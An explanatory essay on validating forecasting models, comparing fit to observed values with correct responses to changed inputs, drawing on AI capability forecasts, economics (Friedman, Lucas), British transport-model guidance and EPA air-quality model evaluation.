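# Validating AI capability forecasts and evaluation models: matching observed values or reproducing responses

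## Two ways to accept a model, and why they can disagree

A capability forecast is a statement, usually from a quantitative model, of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do at a later date or with more resources. One example is the claim that by 2029 AI systems will succeed at half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a month. An evaluation model is a statistical model that turns raw test results into an estimate of current capability. For example, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gives them software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve of success against task length and calls the length at which the curve passes 50% the system's time horizon. Time horizons are not observed directly and depend on the fitted curve as well as the test results, so errors in the curve carry over into forecasts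 that extrapolate them.

Modellers usually begin with calibration, which means adjusting a model's parameters until its outputs agree with data. Validation means checking the model, for a stated purpose, against evidence that wasn't used to calibrate it. The usual check for forecasts is a backtest, in which the model forecasts past outcomes using only data available before they occurred.

Validation can easily turn into calibration. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) describes how hydrologists who model groundwater split their records in two, tune the model on one part and test it against the other. The model typically fits the second part badly, so they tune it again, which makes the second part calibration data too.

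Two rules for accepting a model are in wide use. Under the tolerance criterion, a model is acceptable if its outputs lie within a fixed distance of observed values, such as five points of the true score or 10% of the measured traffic. Under the response criterion, a model is acceptable if its outputs change by about the right amount when a key input changes. British transport modellers apply the response criterion when they check elasticities, the percentage change in an outcome divided by the percentage change in the input that caused it. A tester can apply both rules to evaluation models, using the tolerance criterion to check whether METR's curve predicts success rates on tasks left out of the fit, and the response criterion to check whether the estimated time horizon rises by a sensible amount when the same AI system gets a larger computing budget.

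A model can pass either test and fail the other.

### Two models with one past

Suppose developers have quadrupled the computing power used to train the leading AI systems each year, and the best score on a capability index has risen 12 points each year. In Model A, the whole rise comes from computing power. Quadrupling is two doublings, so each doubling adds 6 points (and a tenfold increase adds about 20). In Model B, half of the rise comes from computing power and half from the passage of time, which stands in for everything else that improves AI systems, mainly better algorithms.

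Model A: score = starting score + 6 × doublings

Model B: score = starting score + 3 × doublings + 6 × years

At two doublings a year, Model A gives 6 × 2 = 12 points and Model B gives 3 × 2 + 6 = 12 points. At any other rate, they give different results.

| Yearly growth in computing power | Model A, points a year | Model B, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Eightfold | 18 | 15 |
| Fourfold (the past rate) | 12 | 12 |
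| Twofold | 6 | 9 |
| None | 0 | 6 |

Model A and Model B give the same number for every past year, so their errors are identical whatever the real scores were. Both models therefore pass or both fail, however tight the tolerance. A longer record does not help if growth was steady throughout. A backtest does not help either, because the models make identical forecasts for the next five years when they are calibrated on the first five.

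Economists call this an identification problem. In the record, the number of doublings is always twice the number of years, so the data show only that the points per year plus twice the points per doubling must equal 12. Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy that condition, including those in Models A and B.

Real growth is never perfectly steady, but the small variations rarely carry enough information to distinguish the two models. If computing power had grown threefold in one year instead of fourfold, Model A would give a rise of about 9.5 points and Model B about 10.8. The index varies by two or three points a year for unrelated reasons, so one such year would not show which model is right.

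A lasting slowdown in growth would eventually show which model to accept. Suppose Model B is correct, growth falls to twofold, and the tolerance is five points. Model A is 3 points too low after one year, so it still passes, and 6 points too low after two years, so it fails. By then, anyone who wanted the model to help decide whether to slow the growth would already have had to decide.

The example also shows compensating errors, which are mistakes that cancel in the tested output but may not cancel elsewhere. If Model B is correct, Model A overstates the effect of each doubling by 3 points and omits 6 points a year of other progress. At two doublings a year, these errors are +6 and −6, so they cancel. At one doubling a year, they are +3 and −6, so Model A's prediction is 3 points too low. Evaluation models can have the same problem. Suppose a test gives an AI system too little computing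 power, which lowers its score by 10 points, but the answers have leaked into its training data, which raises the score by 10. The score is then correct. If the testers fix the computing power but overlook the leak, the score becomes 10 points too high, even though their method has improved. Oreskes and colleagues warn that modellers often have no way to know that errors have cancelled.

A model can also get every response right and still get the values wrong. Model C, for example, has Model B's two effects but a starting score that is 15 points too low. If Model B is correct, Model C would pass a check on responses alone but fail any tolerance tighter than 15 points. Someone who used it to predict when a danger threshold would be crossed would be fifteen months late at the past rate of progress.

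Telling Model A from Model B before a slowdown requires separating the effect of computing power from the effect of time. One way is to compare AI systems that a developer built at the same time, by the same methods, with different amounts of computing power. A system built with a tenth of the computing power should score about 20 points lower under Model A and about 10 points lower under Model B. Another way is to compare systems from different years that were built with the same amount of computing power. Model A implies no difference between their scores, while Model B implies a difference of 6 points a year.

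Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) made the same-time comparison with real systems in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They used two families of AI systems, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same training methods but differ in the computing power used to train them. They plotted time horizon against training computing power on logarithmic scales and found roughly straight lines of similar slope over about four orders of magnitude. The slope is an elasticity of about 0.45, so ten times the computing power goes with a time horizon nearly three times as long. They do not regard the evidence as decisive. It covers only two families, the lines level off somewhat at the top, and most of the time horizons are inferred from other benchmarks.

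Their result complicates the choice between A and B. At OpenAI, total research computing power and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. With an elasticity of 0.45, the direct effect of larger training runs accounts for a little under half of the growth in time horizons, which is close to Model B's split. Yet Whitfill and colleagues predict, as Model A does, that halving the growth of computing power would also halve the growth of time horizons. They attribute the growth that larger training runs don't directly explain to better algorithms, and assume that these come from experiments, that experiments need computing power, and that nothing else limits the pace. When growth in computing power slows, algorithmic progress therefore slows in proportion. In the invented example, Model B's 6 points a year for "time" would fall to 3, and the total would be 3 + 3 = 6, the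 same as in Model A.

So the same-time comparison measures the effect of computing power with algorithms held fixed. Predicting the result of a general slowdown requires the effect once algorithms have had time to adjust. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption about algorithms contestable and note that it rules out a runaway in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more hardware. A response criterion therefore has to specify which input changes, what stays fixed and how long the rest has to adapt.

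### The case for judging by predictions

Milton Friedman's 1953 essay "The Methodology of Positive Economics" is the best-known defence of judging a model by its predictions. Critics at the time complained that economic theories rested on false assumptions, such as that firms calculate exactly how to maximise profit. Friedman replied that science aims to predict things not yet observed, and that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts the class of phenomena it is meant to explain, not by whether its assumptions look realistic.

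His example, in a passage reprinted by the economics website Evonomics, is an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the expert's shots by supposing that the player works out the angles very quickly with the formulas of mechanics. No player does this, but the supposition works because someone who could not reach much the same results would not be an expert.

People often need an answer before anyone understands the mechanism, and a theory with false foundations can supply one. For example, navigators kept using Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the earth at the centre, for centuries after it was refuted (Hausman 2007, *The Philosophy of Economics*).

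Forecasting competitions provide some evidence for this argument. In the first one that Spyros Makridakis organised, published in 1982, forecasters applied a range of methods to 1,001 economic, business and demographic time series. Simple methods such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight, did about as well as far more complex ones. These simple methods don't explain why a series changes, so requiring a correct mechanism would have excluded them without making forecasts more accurate.

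Critics have attacked the phrase "class of phenomena" in Friedman's argument. Hausman (2012), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, points out that a theory's assumptions are themselves testable, so the distinction between assumptions and predictions is superficial. When Richard Lester and others surveyed businesses and reported results at odds with the theory, Friedman dismissed the results as irrelevant, but Hausman considers them failed predictions like any other. His title refers to buying a used car. Even if a good car is simply one that drives safely, economically and comfortably, a buyer needs more than a road test, because the buyer also wants to know how the car will run next year and on other roads. Inspecting the engine provides evidence about this that the road test does not.

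A follower of Friedman could fairly reply that if the question is what happens when growth in computing power slows, then predictions about slowdowns are among those that matter, and Model A or Model B will fail on them. On this view, the response criterion is the demand for good predictions, applied to changes. That seems logically right, but in practice modellers can score only predictions for which outcomes exist. When an input has followed one path for years, nearly all of those outcomes come from that path, so a long record of success is little evidence of how a model will perform on any other.

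### The case for judging by responses

In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas made the objection in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, a paper that changed economics. Governments were using large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. The models forecast the next few quarters well, and Lucas praised them for it, but he argued that this success was no evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy.

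The argument runs as follows. Write the model as

next state = F(present state, policy, θ, chance)

where θ is a set of numbers, estimated from past data, that describe how households and firms behave. To compare policies, the economist changes the policy term and keeps θ. But θ summarises decisions, and people make decisions in the light of what they expect, including what they expect of policy. If the policy changes and people understand the change, θ changes with it. The old estimate was accurate and has ceased to apply.

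Lucas worked through the trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose that firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for higher demand for their own goods. While average inflation stays steady, an economist will find a stable relation between higher inflation and higher output. The relation will fit the data well and help with next year's forecast. But if the government permanently raises inflation to increase output, firms will come to expect the higher rate, so they will produce no more than usual.

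Lucas also estimated the size of such errors. Earlier economists had estimated how much a tax credit would raise investment, implicitly assuming that firms thought the credit was permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to lapse has a reason to buy equipment now. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, Lucas calculated that a credit firms know to be brief and frequent has about seven times the effect of a permanent one. The ratio is about 4.5 for a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one. He expected more realistic delays in investment to lower these ratios somewhat.

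Lucas explained why the forecasters still did well. They kept correcting their models. When an equation had erred in one direction for several quarters, they shifted its constant term to compensate, which amounts to letting θ drift and following it. Forecasts for the next quarter stay accurate because θ has little time to move. Over a long horizon the drift accumulates without limit, so a model with small short-run errors can still have arbitrarily large long-run errors. He added that relying on these models for policy work isn't safe even in the short run, because an explicitly temporary tax would change spending habits at once.

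Something similar could plausibly happen in AI. Developers choose how to divide their effort between larger training runs and better algorithms. If chips became scarce, they would have reason to move researchers towards methods that need fewer of them, and the 6 points a year in Model B might rise. Nobody could estimate that change from data collected when chips were plentiful.

Oreskes and colleagues reached a related conclusion from logic. Arguing that a correct model would match the data, that the data match, and that the model is therefore correct is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. In their example, someone promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds that person at home cannot conclude that it is raining. The inference about the model would hold only in a closed system, where every component is independently established as correct. Models of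 groundwater or climate describe open systems. Their inputs are incompletely known, outside conditions can change, and more than one model can produce the same output. Oreskes and colleagues also report that five follow-up studies compared forecasts from groundwater models with later events and none found an accurate forecast, although such models often reproduce past data well. Either the modellers had misunderstood the system or the conditions driving it had changed.

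This supports the response criterion less than it may appear to. If a match with observed values cannot prove a model correct, neither can a match with an observed response, since two wrong models may respond alike to one change and differently to the next. Oreskes and colleagues do grant that confirmation comes in degrees and grows with the number and diversity of the observations. An observed response is therefore valuable because it is a different kind of observation from another year of data on the same trend.

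Part of the disagreement is also about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996) noted that some writers on ecological modelling called validation essential and others called it impossible. It is impossible if it means proving that a model is true, but routine if it means showing that a model is good enough for a stated use. Oreskes and colleagues had already objected that the second meaning leaves open who decides what is good enough. Someone has to choose the standard, whether it is a tolerance of 10% or "about the right amount".

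Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent proposed as a replacement is open to Lucas's own critique. Governments also respond to circumstances, so people can partly foresee a change of policy, and their earlier behaviour already reflects the chance that it would come. Keynesian economists had a more practical objection. They questioned whether the critique explained the joint rise of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s, and tried to measure how much behaviour had shifted when policy did. They were right to try to measure this, because Lucas showed that a model's parameters can move when policy changes, but not how much they move in any given case.

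The main difficulty with the response criterion is that someone has to know the right response. Observed values are plentiful, but observations of what happens when only one input changes are scarce and often impossible to arrange. Modellers who lack them may take the "right" response from theory or older models, and the check then measures agreement among modellers. The tolerance criterion cannot distinguish A from B, but it does compare a model with observed values.

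### Continuing a trend and changing an input

The two criteria suit different uses. One use is to predict what will happen if present trends continue. A company that plans to keep expanding its computing power fourfold a year, and wants to know when its systems will pass some threshold, can safely use Model A or Model B, but Model C would mislead it despite reproducing responses faultlessly. The company needs an accurate level and trend, so a good record against observed values is the proper evidence.

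The other use is to predict what a change of policy or resources would do. A government considering limits on advanced chips needs to know how scores would respond. Suppose the threshold lies 36 points above today's best score, which developers would reach in three years at the past rate. If the limits cut growth in computing power to twofold, developers would reach it in six years under Model A and in four under Model B, so the policy would delay them by either three years or one. Both models fit the past record equally well. Companies also need to predict responses when they choose among designs for a training run. Scaling laws (fitted curves relating an AI system's error to its size and training data) have fitted well and still implied the wrong size.

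An input can also depart from its past trend without any government decision. Whitfill and colleagues built their model because it is unclear whether computing power will keep growing at its past rate through 2030. As an illustration, they used OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. The projected date for reaching a one-month time horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. A forecaster who extends the trend line assumes that computing power will keep growing at its past rate, even if the forecast doesn't mention computing power.

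The cause of a slowdown matters as well as its size. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their model. If investment dries up, computing power and staff both grow more slowly, and halving both growth rates halves the growth of time horizons, as before. If only computing power slows while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, they roughly estimate that time horizons grow about 45% more slowly instead of 50%. This difference is small, but it would be larger if researchers contributed more to progress. It is hard to tell from past data how much they contribute, because money, chips and staff all rose together.

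## Transport models in Britain: traffic counts and price elasticities

Britain's Department for Transport asks modellers to apply both criteria to the same models. Its Transport Analysis Guidance (TAG) is a set of manuals for estimating the effects of a new road, rail service or charge. These estimates go into the business case for the scheme.

A full model of this kind has two main parts. A highway assignment model divides the area into zones and starts from a trip matrix, a table of how many vehicles travel from each zone to each other zone in an average hour. It assigns each trip to the route that takes the least time and money combined, and reassigns trips as busier roads slow down, until no driver could do better by switching routes. A variable demand model predicts how the trip matrix changes when travel takes more or less time or money, since people may change destination, take the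 bus, travel at another hour or stay at home. Modellers check the assignment model mainly against traffic counts and the demand model mainly against elasticities.

### Matching the counts

The tolerances for road traffic are in the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M3.1 Highway Assignment Modelling* (2026). Modellers compare the hourly flow on each road in the model with the flow counted on the real road. A fixed percentage would be a poor standard for this. An error of 50% on a lane that carries 100 vehicles an hour is only 50 vehicles, while 5% of the traffic on a large motorway is several hundred. British modellers therefore use the GEH statistic, which carries the initials of its inventor, Geoffrey E. Havers:

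GEH = √( 2(M − C)² / (M + C) )

GEH is √(2(M − C)² / (M + C)), where M is the modelled hourly flow and C is the counted one. The guideline is a GEH below 5 on more than 85% of the roads compared. If the model has 150 vehicles where the count is 100, GEH is about 4.5 and the road passes despite an error of 50%. If the model has 11,500 vehicles where the count is 10,000, GEH is about 14.5 and the road fails, although the error is only 15%.

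Modellers can also use flow bands. The modelled flow must be within 100 vehicles of counts below 700, within 15% of counts from 700 to 2,700, and within 400 vehicles of higher counts. The department accepts a road that meets either standard. The two standards are broadly consistent, but they differ on quiet roads.

| Vehicles counted in an hour | Largest overestimate with GEH below 5 | Largest overestimate under the flow bands |
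|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56 (56%) | 100 (100%) |
| 1,000 | 164 (16%) | 150 (15%) |
| 2,500 | 256 (10%) | 375 (15%) |
| 10,000 | 506 (5%) | 400 (4%) |

There are also tolerances for screenlines and journey times. A screenline is an imaginary line across the map that cuts several roads, usually five or more. The total modelled flow across it should be within 5% of the total count on nearly all screenlines. Modelled journey times should be within 15% of surveyed times, or within a minute if that is more, on over 85% of routes.

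These guidelines don't limit how far modelled traffic can differ from the counts on the remaining 15% of roads. The department asks modellers to examine the outliers and map where the model fits poorly, because a poor fit next to the proposed scheme matters more than one at the edge of the area.

A model can match traffic counts perfectly even if its trip matrix is badly wrong. Suppose a main road runs from a western village through a town to an eastern village, and surveyors count 1,000 eastbound vehicles an hour on each side of the town. In one matrix, 1,000 vehicles drive from the western village to the eastern one. In another, 1,000 drive from the western village to the town, and a different 1,000 drive from the town to the eastern village. Both matrices reproduce both counts exactly, with a GEH of zero. A bypass could take 1,000 vehicles an hour out of the town under the first matrix,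 but none under the second.

Modellers run into this problem when they use matrix estimation, which raises or lowers the entries in the trip matrix until the modelled flows agree better with the counts. A model with 500 zones has 250,000 entries and far fewer counts, so many different matrices will fit. Matrix estimation can also create compensating errors. If a junction has too little capacity in the model, modelled traffic will avoid it, and the procedure may make up the shortfall by adding trips that nobody takes. The count then matches, but the junction's capacity is still wrong. The department tells modellers to find such faults before adjusting the matrix, and to apply counts in groups, because forcing agreement at single sites makes the problem worse.

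It also limits how much matrix estimation may change the original matrix. For example, the average trip length and the traffic between any two large sectors of the map should each change by no more than 5%. If modellers cannot match the counts within those limits, they should keep to the limits and report a poorer fit. The Department for Transport adds that the guidelines for counts are not targets, and that a model can meet them and be unfit for its purpose, or miss them and still be usable. This is good advice, but keeping the adjusted matrix close to the original helps only if the original was about right.

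### Changing the price of fuel

Demand responses directly affect the value of a scheme. Widening a congested road makes journeys faster, which attracts new traffic that slows the road down again. A model that keeps the trip matrix fixed leaves out this new traffic, so it overstates the time saved. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M2.1 Variable Demand Modelling* (2024) generally lets modellers leave out demand responses only when a preliminary calculation shows that they change the benefits by no more than 10% in the opening year and 15% ten to fifteen years later.

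Traffic counts are almost useless for checking these responses. The department prefers incremental demand models, which start from the base-year trip matrix and predict only changes to it. If travel costs stay the same, an incremental model returns the matrix it started with, however sensitive its travellers are to cost. A model in which drivers barely respond to fuel prices will therefore fit the base-year counts as well as one in which they respond strongly, just as Models A and B fitted the same past.

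Calibrating the demand model on good local data isn't enough either. A travel survey from a single year shows that people who live far from the shops travel differently from people who live nearby, but not what either group would do if fuel became more expensive. The department gives essentially this reason for its second test, which is that a model that reproduces base-year travel patterns satisfactorily may still mispredict how demand responds when costs change over time or because of a scheme. Lucas had said much the same of economic models with good forecasting records.

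The second test is called realism testing. The modeller takes the base-year model and raises the cost of fuel by 10%, leaving other running costs unchanged. The demand model then predicts less driving. Less traffic makes journeys faster, which draws some drivers back, so the modeller runs the demand and assignment models in turn until trips and costs are consistent with each other. The department measures the remaining inconsistency as a percentage and wants modellers to act if it exceeds 0.2%. The modeller has to repeat the runs because observed elasticities already include the effects of congestion.

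The modeller then computes

elasticity = (log V₁ − log V₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

where V is the amount of travel, C is the cost, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the change. If a 10% rise in fuel cost reduces car travel by 2%, the elasticity is log 0.98 / log 1.10, or −0.212. Dividing one percentage by the other would give −0.2, and for small changes the two methods nearly agree.

The modeller also has to decide which travel to count. A regional model usually includes lorries and cars that are only passing through the region, and it often treats those trips as fixed. Including them in V pulls the elasticity towards zero. The department therefore asks for two versions of the fuel elasticity, one using only car trips that can change in the model and the other using all car traffic on a specified part of the road network.

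These are the accepted ranges in the May 2024 edition, with the fall in travel that each implies after a 10% rise in cost or time.

| What rises by 10% | Accepted elasticity | Fall in travel |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cost (car kilometres) | −0.15 to −0.35 | 1.4% to 3.3% |
| Public transport fares, all modes (trips) | −0.2 to −0.9 | 1.9% to 8.2% |
| Bus fares (trips) | −0.35 to −0.9 | 3.3% to 8.2% |
| Rail fares (trips) | −0.7 to −1.5 | 6.5% to 13.3% |
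| London Underground fares (trips) | −0.2 to −0.6 | 1.9% to 5.6% |
| Car journey time (car trips) | no stronger than −0.75 | at most 6.9% |

Most of the ranges come from two statistical summaries of British research. The summary for prices draws on 2,023 estimates from 204 studies published between 1968 and 2020, and the one for travel times draws on 386 estimates from 47 studies. The department set the target ranges at one standard deviation either side of the mean of the relevant studies. The range for public transport fares as a whole comes instead from a 2004 review by TRL, a transport research organisation.

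The department enforces the elasticity ranges more strictly than the count guidelines. A model that misses the count guidelines may still be usable, but modellers should not appraise a scheme with a model whose responses are implausible unless they can argue convincingly that local circumstances explain those responses.

Even so, the fuel range is wide, with the strongest accepted response more than twice the weakest. If those elasticities also held for a very large change, doubling fuel costs would cut driving by about 10% in one acceptable model and 22% in another. A government that wanted to use fuel duty to reduce traffic would therefore get very different estimates of its effect depending on which model it used. RAND's *Road traffic demand elasticities*, a review of published estimates, found an even wider spread for fuel prices, from −0.1 to −0.5.

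The estimates vary partly because the studies contain errors and partly because people in different places respond differently, and a range of one standard deviation does not separate these causes. The department expects the response to be weaker than the average of −0.25 where trips are short or most people already drive, and stronger where the opposite is true, but it concedes that the size of these effects is hard to estimate. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about a third of them lie more than one standard deviation from the average. An accurate model of an unusual town could therefore fail the test, and its builders would have to justify it.

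The department considers a model more plausible if its fuel elasticity is near −0.1 for business trips and near −0.4 for long leisure trips, and if responses are weaker in the rush hour than at other times. It acknowledges that there is "little or no empirical evidence" for these differences and that they are simply what most models show. Modellers whose results differ must explain why, so at this level of detail the response criterion compares models with other models.

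### Adjusting a model until it passes

If a model fails the realism test, the Department for Transport tells the modeller to adjust its parameters until it passes. Modellers can change the sensitivity parameters, the value travellers place on their time, or the cost damping, which is how much less a given extra cost matters on long trips.

In models of destination choice, the chance that someone picks a destination is usually proportional to exp(−λ × cost), where λ is the sensitivity parameter and cost is measured in minutes. If two workplaces are equally attractive but one is ten minutes further away by car, 66% of commuters choose the nearer one when λ is 0.065, the median for commuting by car in seven British models. When λ is 0.113, the highest value in those models, 76% do. A higher λ makes people more sensitive to every cost, including fuel, so a modeller whose model gives a fuel elasticity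 of −0.40 can lower λ and the related parameters until the elasticity is −0.34.

Adjusting the model until it passes is calibration, so the pass is no longer independent evidence that the model is right. The adjustment still has some value because it brings the results of many British studies into a model that might otherwise have had no good source for its responses. An adjusted model is probably better than one with an elasticity of −0.8. But a reader of the final report can't tell from the elasticity alone whether the model predicted −0.34 or was tuned to it, so the department requires modellers to record and report the changes.

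Adjusting λ can also offset one error with another. If a model's travellers place too little value on their time, they respond too strongly to fuel costs. Lowering λ instead of correcting the value of time can make the fuel elasticity acceptable, but the travellers then respond too weakly to faster journeys, which are the main benefit of most new roads. The separate test of car journey time may not reveal this error, because it sets only an upper limit on the response.

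The department has several safeguards against careless tuning. Modellers who borrow their parameters from elsewhere should start from the median values, change them simply and systematically, and expect questions if they move more than 25% from the median. They may go further in models with cost damping. When modellers have estimated the parameters from local data, the department sees less scope for changing them. It also suggests testing the model's responses to parking charges and tolls where observations exist. A model tuned to fuel costs passes a genuine test if it then gives the right response to a toll, provided nobody adjusts it afterwards.

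The standard can also change, so the same model could pass under one edition and fail under the next. The Department for Transport's *Forthcoming change* (2024), a notice to modellers, announced the ranges in the table above and attributed them to new analyses by the transport economist Mark Wardman. The method for testing car journey time also changed. Modellers had previously run the demand model only once, without letting congestion settle, because the old target came from a survey that asked people to choose between hypothetical journeys. The new target comes from observed long-run elasticities, and modellers must now run the model until it settles fully.

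This is a reasonable trade-off for better evidence, but a claim that a model has passed realism testing needs to specify which edition of the guidance was used. The Department for Transport updated the unit again on 11 December 2025, after giving notice of a correction to its advice, according to the unit's web page, *TAG unit M2-1 variable demand modelling* (2020).

### The National Transport Model

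The Department for Transport has tested its own model in both ways. A team led by the engineering company Atkins built version 5 of the National Transport Model, which covers England in enough detail to show individual roads. The department wanted to use it for questions such as where to invest in major roads and what road charging would do. The department's *NTM Future Development Quality Report* (2019) sets out the standards that it agreed with the team.

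They relaxed the tolerances for traffic but kept the usual ranges for elasticities with respect to fuel costs and public transport fares. The team had to match counts on 75% of roads instead of 85%, and screenline totals had to be within 10% on four-fifths of screenlines instead of within 5% on nearly all. They reasoned that TAG mainly addresses local schemes and regional studies, so full compliance might be neither possible nor appropriate for a national model. That seems right for national policy, where the total response matters more than the flow on any one road, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to use the model to study a particular motorway. The two sides also agreed to stop after at most four rounds of calibration and validation of the highway model, which limited how much it could be tuned.

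The team used travel diaries from a national survey to estimate how people choose destinations and modes. It then checked whether the model reproduced the shares of car, bus and rail travel and the lengths of trips, first on the same diaries and then in the full model. Comparing the model with the diaries that supplied its parameters shows only that the estimation worked, although the Department for Transport calls this independent validation. The elasticity ranges come from studies outside that sample, so they were the more independent part of the check.

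One simplification in the highway model shows how a model can fit the base year and still respond wrongly. The model does not contain every street in towns and cities, so the team gave urban areas fixed speeds that reflect congestion in 2015, the base year. Fixed speeds are adequate for reproducing 2015, but in a forecast they would stay the same however much traffic grew. The team therefore added a rule that lowers urban speeds as the number of trips grows. The rule does not account for changes in road capacity, so building more roads in a city would not raise these speeds.

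The team ran a sensitivity test in which drivers paid charges on parts of the road network, but England has no national road charge with which to compare the result. The nearest evidence is the model's response to fuel costs. It should carry over to road charges unless drivers treat a pound spent on a charge differently from a pound spent on fuel, for example because they can avoid a charge, but not fuel costs, by taking another road.

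### Evidence from after a road opens

Modellers carry out both tests on the base-year model, and neither compares a forecast with the traffic that later appeared. One way to test a model over time is back-casting, which means running it for an earlier year and comparing the results with what happened then. The Department for Transport's *National Transport Model Version 2R Peer Review* (2020) covers a back-casting exercise and the realism tests for the older national model.

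A new road offers a more direct check, because it changes real travel costs and surveyors can count the traffic before and after. Comparing the counts with the forecast tests both the predicted level of traffic and the predicted response to the road. If traffic is 10% below the forecast, the model may have exaggerated the response, or the forecasters may have overestimated employment or population, or underestimated fuel prices. Modellers can separate these explanations by rerunning the original model with the actual population, employment and fuel prices.

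They also have to wait for travellers to adapt. According to the studies behind the elasticity ranges, which mostly concern rail, people who make trips of under 20 miles show 59% of their long-run response to a price change after one year, 83% after two, and all of it after about six. If drivers adapt to a new road at a similar pace, a correct long-run forecast of new traffic would look far too high when compared with a count taken a year after opening.

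## Air-quality and climate models: scoring the response to emissions

In 2003 and 2004, power plants in the eastern United States cut their emissions of nitrogen oxides by about 40%, and instruments in the chimneys recorded the cuts. American air-quality modellers could therefore test how well their models predicted the response to lower emissions. They could do this sooner than transport modellers, who may wait years to learn whether drivers respond to a new road as predicted.

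The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the cuts to test its Community Multiscale Air Quality model (CMAQ). CMAQ divides the map into grid cells and calculates, hour by hour, how pollutants enter each cell, react with one another and blow into the next. Ozone, one of these pollutants, forms in sunlight from nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds. Nitrogen oxides come mostly from burning fuel, and organic compounds from sources such as petrol vapour and trees. Cutting nitrogen oxides usually lowers ozone, but where organic compounds are scarcer, as in some cities, the same cut has little effect or even raises ozone. Because the effect depends on this balance, a model can reproduce current ozone levels and still mispredict how they would change after a cut.

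### Four kinds of evaluation

EPA's *CMAQ Model Evaluation Framework* divides the testing of the model into four kinds, following a proposal that Dennis and colleagues made in 2010.

| Evaluation | What the evaluators examine |
|---|---|
| Operational | How closely modelled pollution matches measured pollution |
| Diagnostic | Whether the model gets its results for the right reasons, or through compensating errors |
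| Dynamic | Whether modelled pollution changes as measured pollution did when emissions or weather changed |
| Probabilistic | How much confidence the results deserve, given the uncertainty in the inputs and the science |

Operational evaluation applies the tolerance criterion, and dynamic evaluation applies the response criterion. The EPA always starts with an operational evaluation but warns that this type of evaluation often doesn't show why a model and the measurements disagree.

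Two statistics do most of the work in an operational evaluation. With M for a modelled value and O for the observed one,

normalised mean bias = Σ(M − O) / ΣO

normalised mean error = Σ|M − O| / ΣO

Suppose two monitors each record 80 parts per billion (ppb) of ozone, and the model gives 72 at one and 88 at the other. The mean bias is zero because the two errors cancel, but the mean absolute error is 10% of the observed value.

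The usual benchmarks come from Emery and colleagues (2017), who based them on published studies of North America. About a third of those studies met the stricter level, called the goal, and about two-thirds met the looser one, called the criterion.

| Statistic for ozone | Goal | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised mean bias | within 5% | within 15% |
| Normalised mean error | below 15% | below 25% |
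| Correlation with measurements | above 0.75 | above 0.50 |

Modellers still follow these guidelines, for example in *Regional Impacts of Unconventional Oil and Gas Operations on Ozone*, which uses measurements from 2023 and 2024. But the benchmarks only rank a model against others. They aren't based on how accurate a model must be for a decision about emissions.

### Forecasting with a ratio

US states whose air breaches the national ozone standard must show that their planned emission cuts will bring it into compliance. The test uses the design value. To calculate it, officials find the highest eight-hour average ozone level for each day, take the fourth-highest of these in each year, and average the results over three years. A design value of up to 84 ppb met the 1997 standard, and the 2008 standard lowered the limit to 75 ppb.

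EPA used to have states compare the model's future ozone directly with the standard. Draft guidance in 1999 replaced this with a ratio, and the final guidance of 2007 kept it, as Foley, Dolwick and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic evaluation of CMAQ part II*, explain. The ratio is the relative response factor:

relative response factor = modelled future ozone / modelled present ozone

forecast design value = measured design value × relative response factor

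Suppose measured ozone is 80 ppb, and the model gives 90 ppb now and 81 ppb after the planned cuts. The factor is 81/90, or 0.9, so the forecast is 80 × 0.9 = 72 ppb. The model's present ozone is 12.5% too high, but the error cancels if its future ozone is too high by the same percentage. If the model is instead 10 ppb too high both times, giving 90 and 82 when the true values are 80 and 72, the error cancels only partly and the forecast is 72.9 ppb.

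An error in the modelled response does not cancel. If the planned emission cuts would actually lower ozone by 20%, from 80 ppb to 64 ppb, a model that predicts a 10% fall gives a forecast of 72 ppb, however well it matches current ozone measurements. British transport modellers accept the same trade-off when they use incremental demand models.

EPA's 2007 method averages modelled ozone over days on which the model gives at least 85 ppb in the base year. If there are fewer than ten such days, it uses the ten highest, provided they reach 70 ppb. It then averages the same days from the future run, which combines future emissions with the base year's weather. The method uses high-ozone days because they respond more strongly to emission cuts. In CMAQ, the ratio of future to base-year ozone for a single day falls as base-year ozone rises and levels off at around 80 ppb, so averaging over ordinary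 days would understate the improvement on the days that determine compliance.

### The power-plant cuts of 2003 and 2004

A dynamic evaluation needs a large, accurately measured cut in emissions, followed by a detectable change in air quality. *Dynamic evaluation of regional air quality models* (Gilliland, Hogrefe and colleagues, 2008) used an EPA rule that met both conditions. The rule, the NOx SIP Call, required 21 eastern states to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by the end of May 2004. The states made the cuts at power plants, where monitors in the chimneys record emissions every hour.

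Gilliland and colleagues ran CMAQ for the summer of 2002, before the cuts, and for the summers of 2004 and 2005. Between summer 2002 and summer 2005, power-plant emissions fell from 858,000 to 513,000 tons. Estimated emissions from road vehicles fell by 18%, and the total from all major sources fell by 17%. Summer 2004 was cool and wet, which keeps ozone low, while summer 2005 was hot, like 2002. Comparing 2002 with both later summers gave the team some idea of how much the weather contributed.

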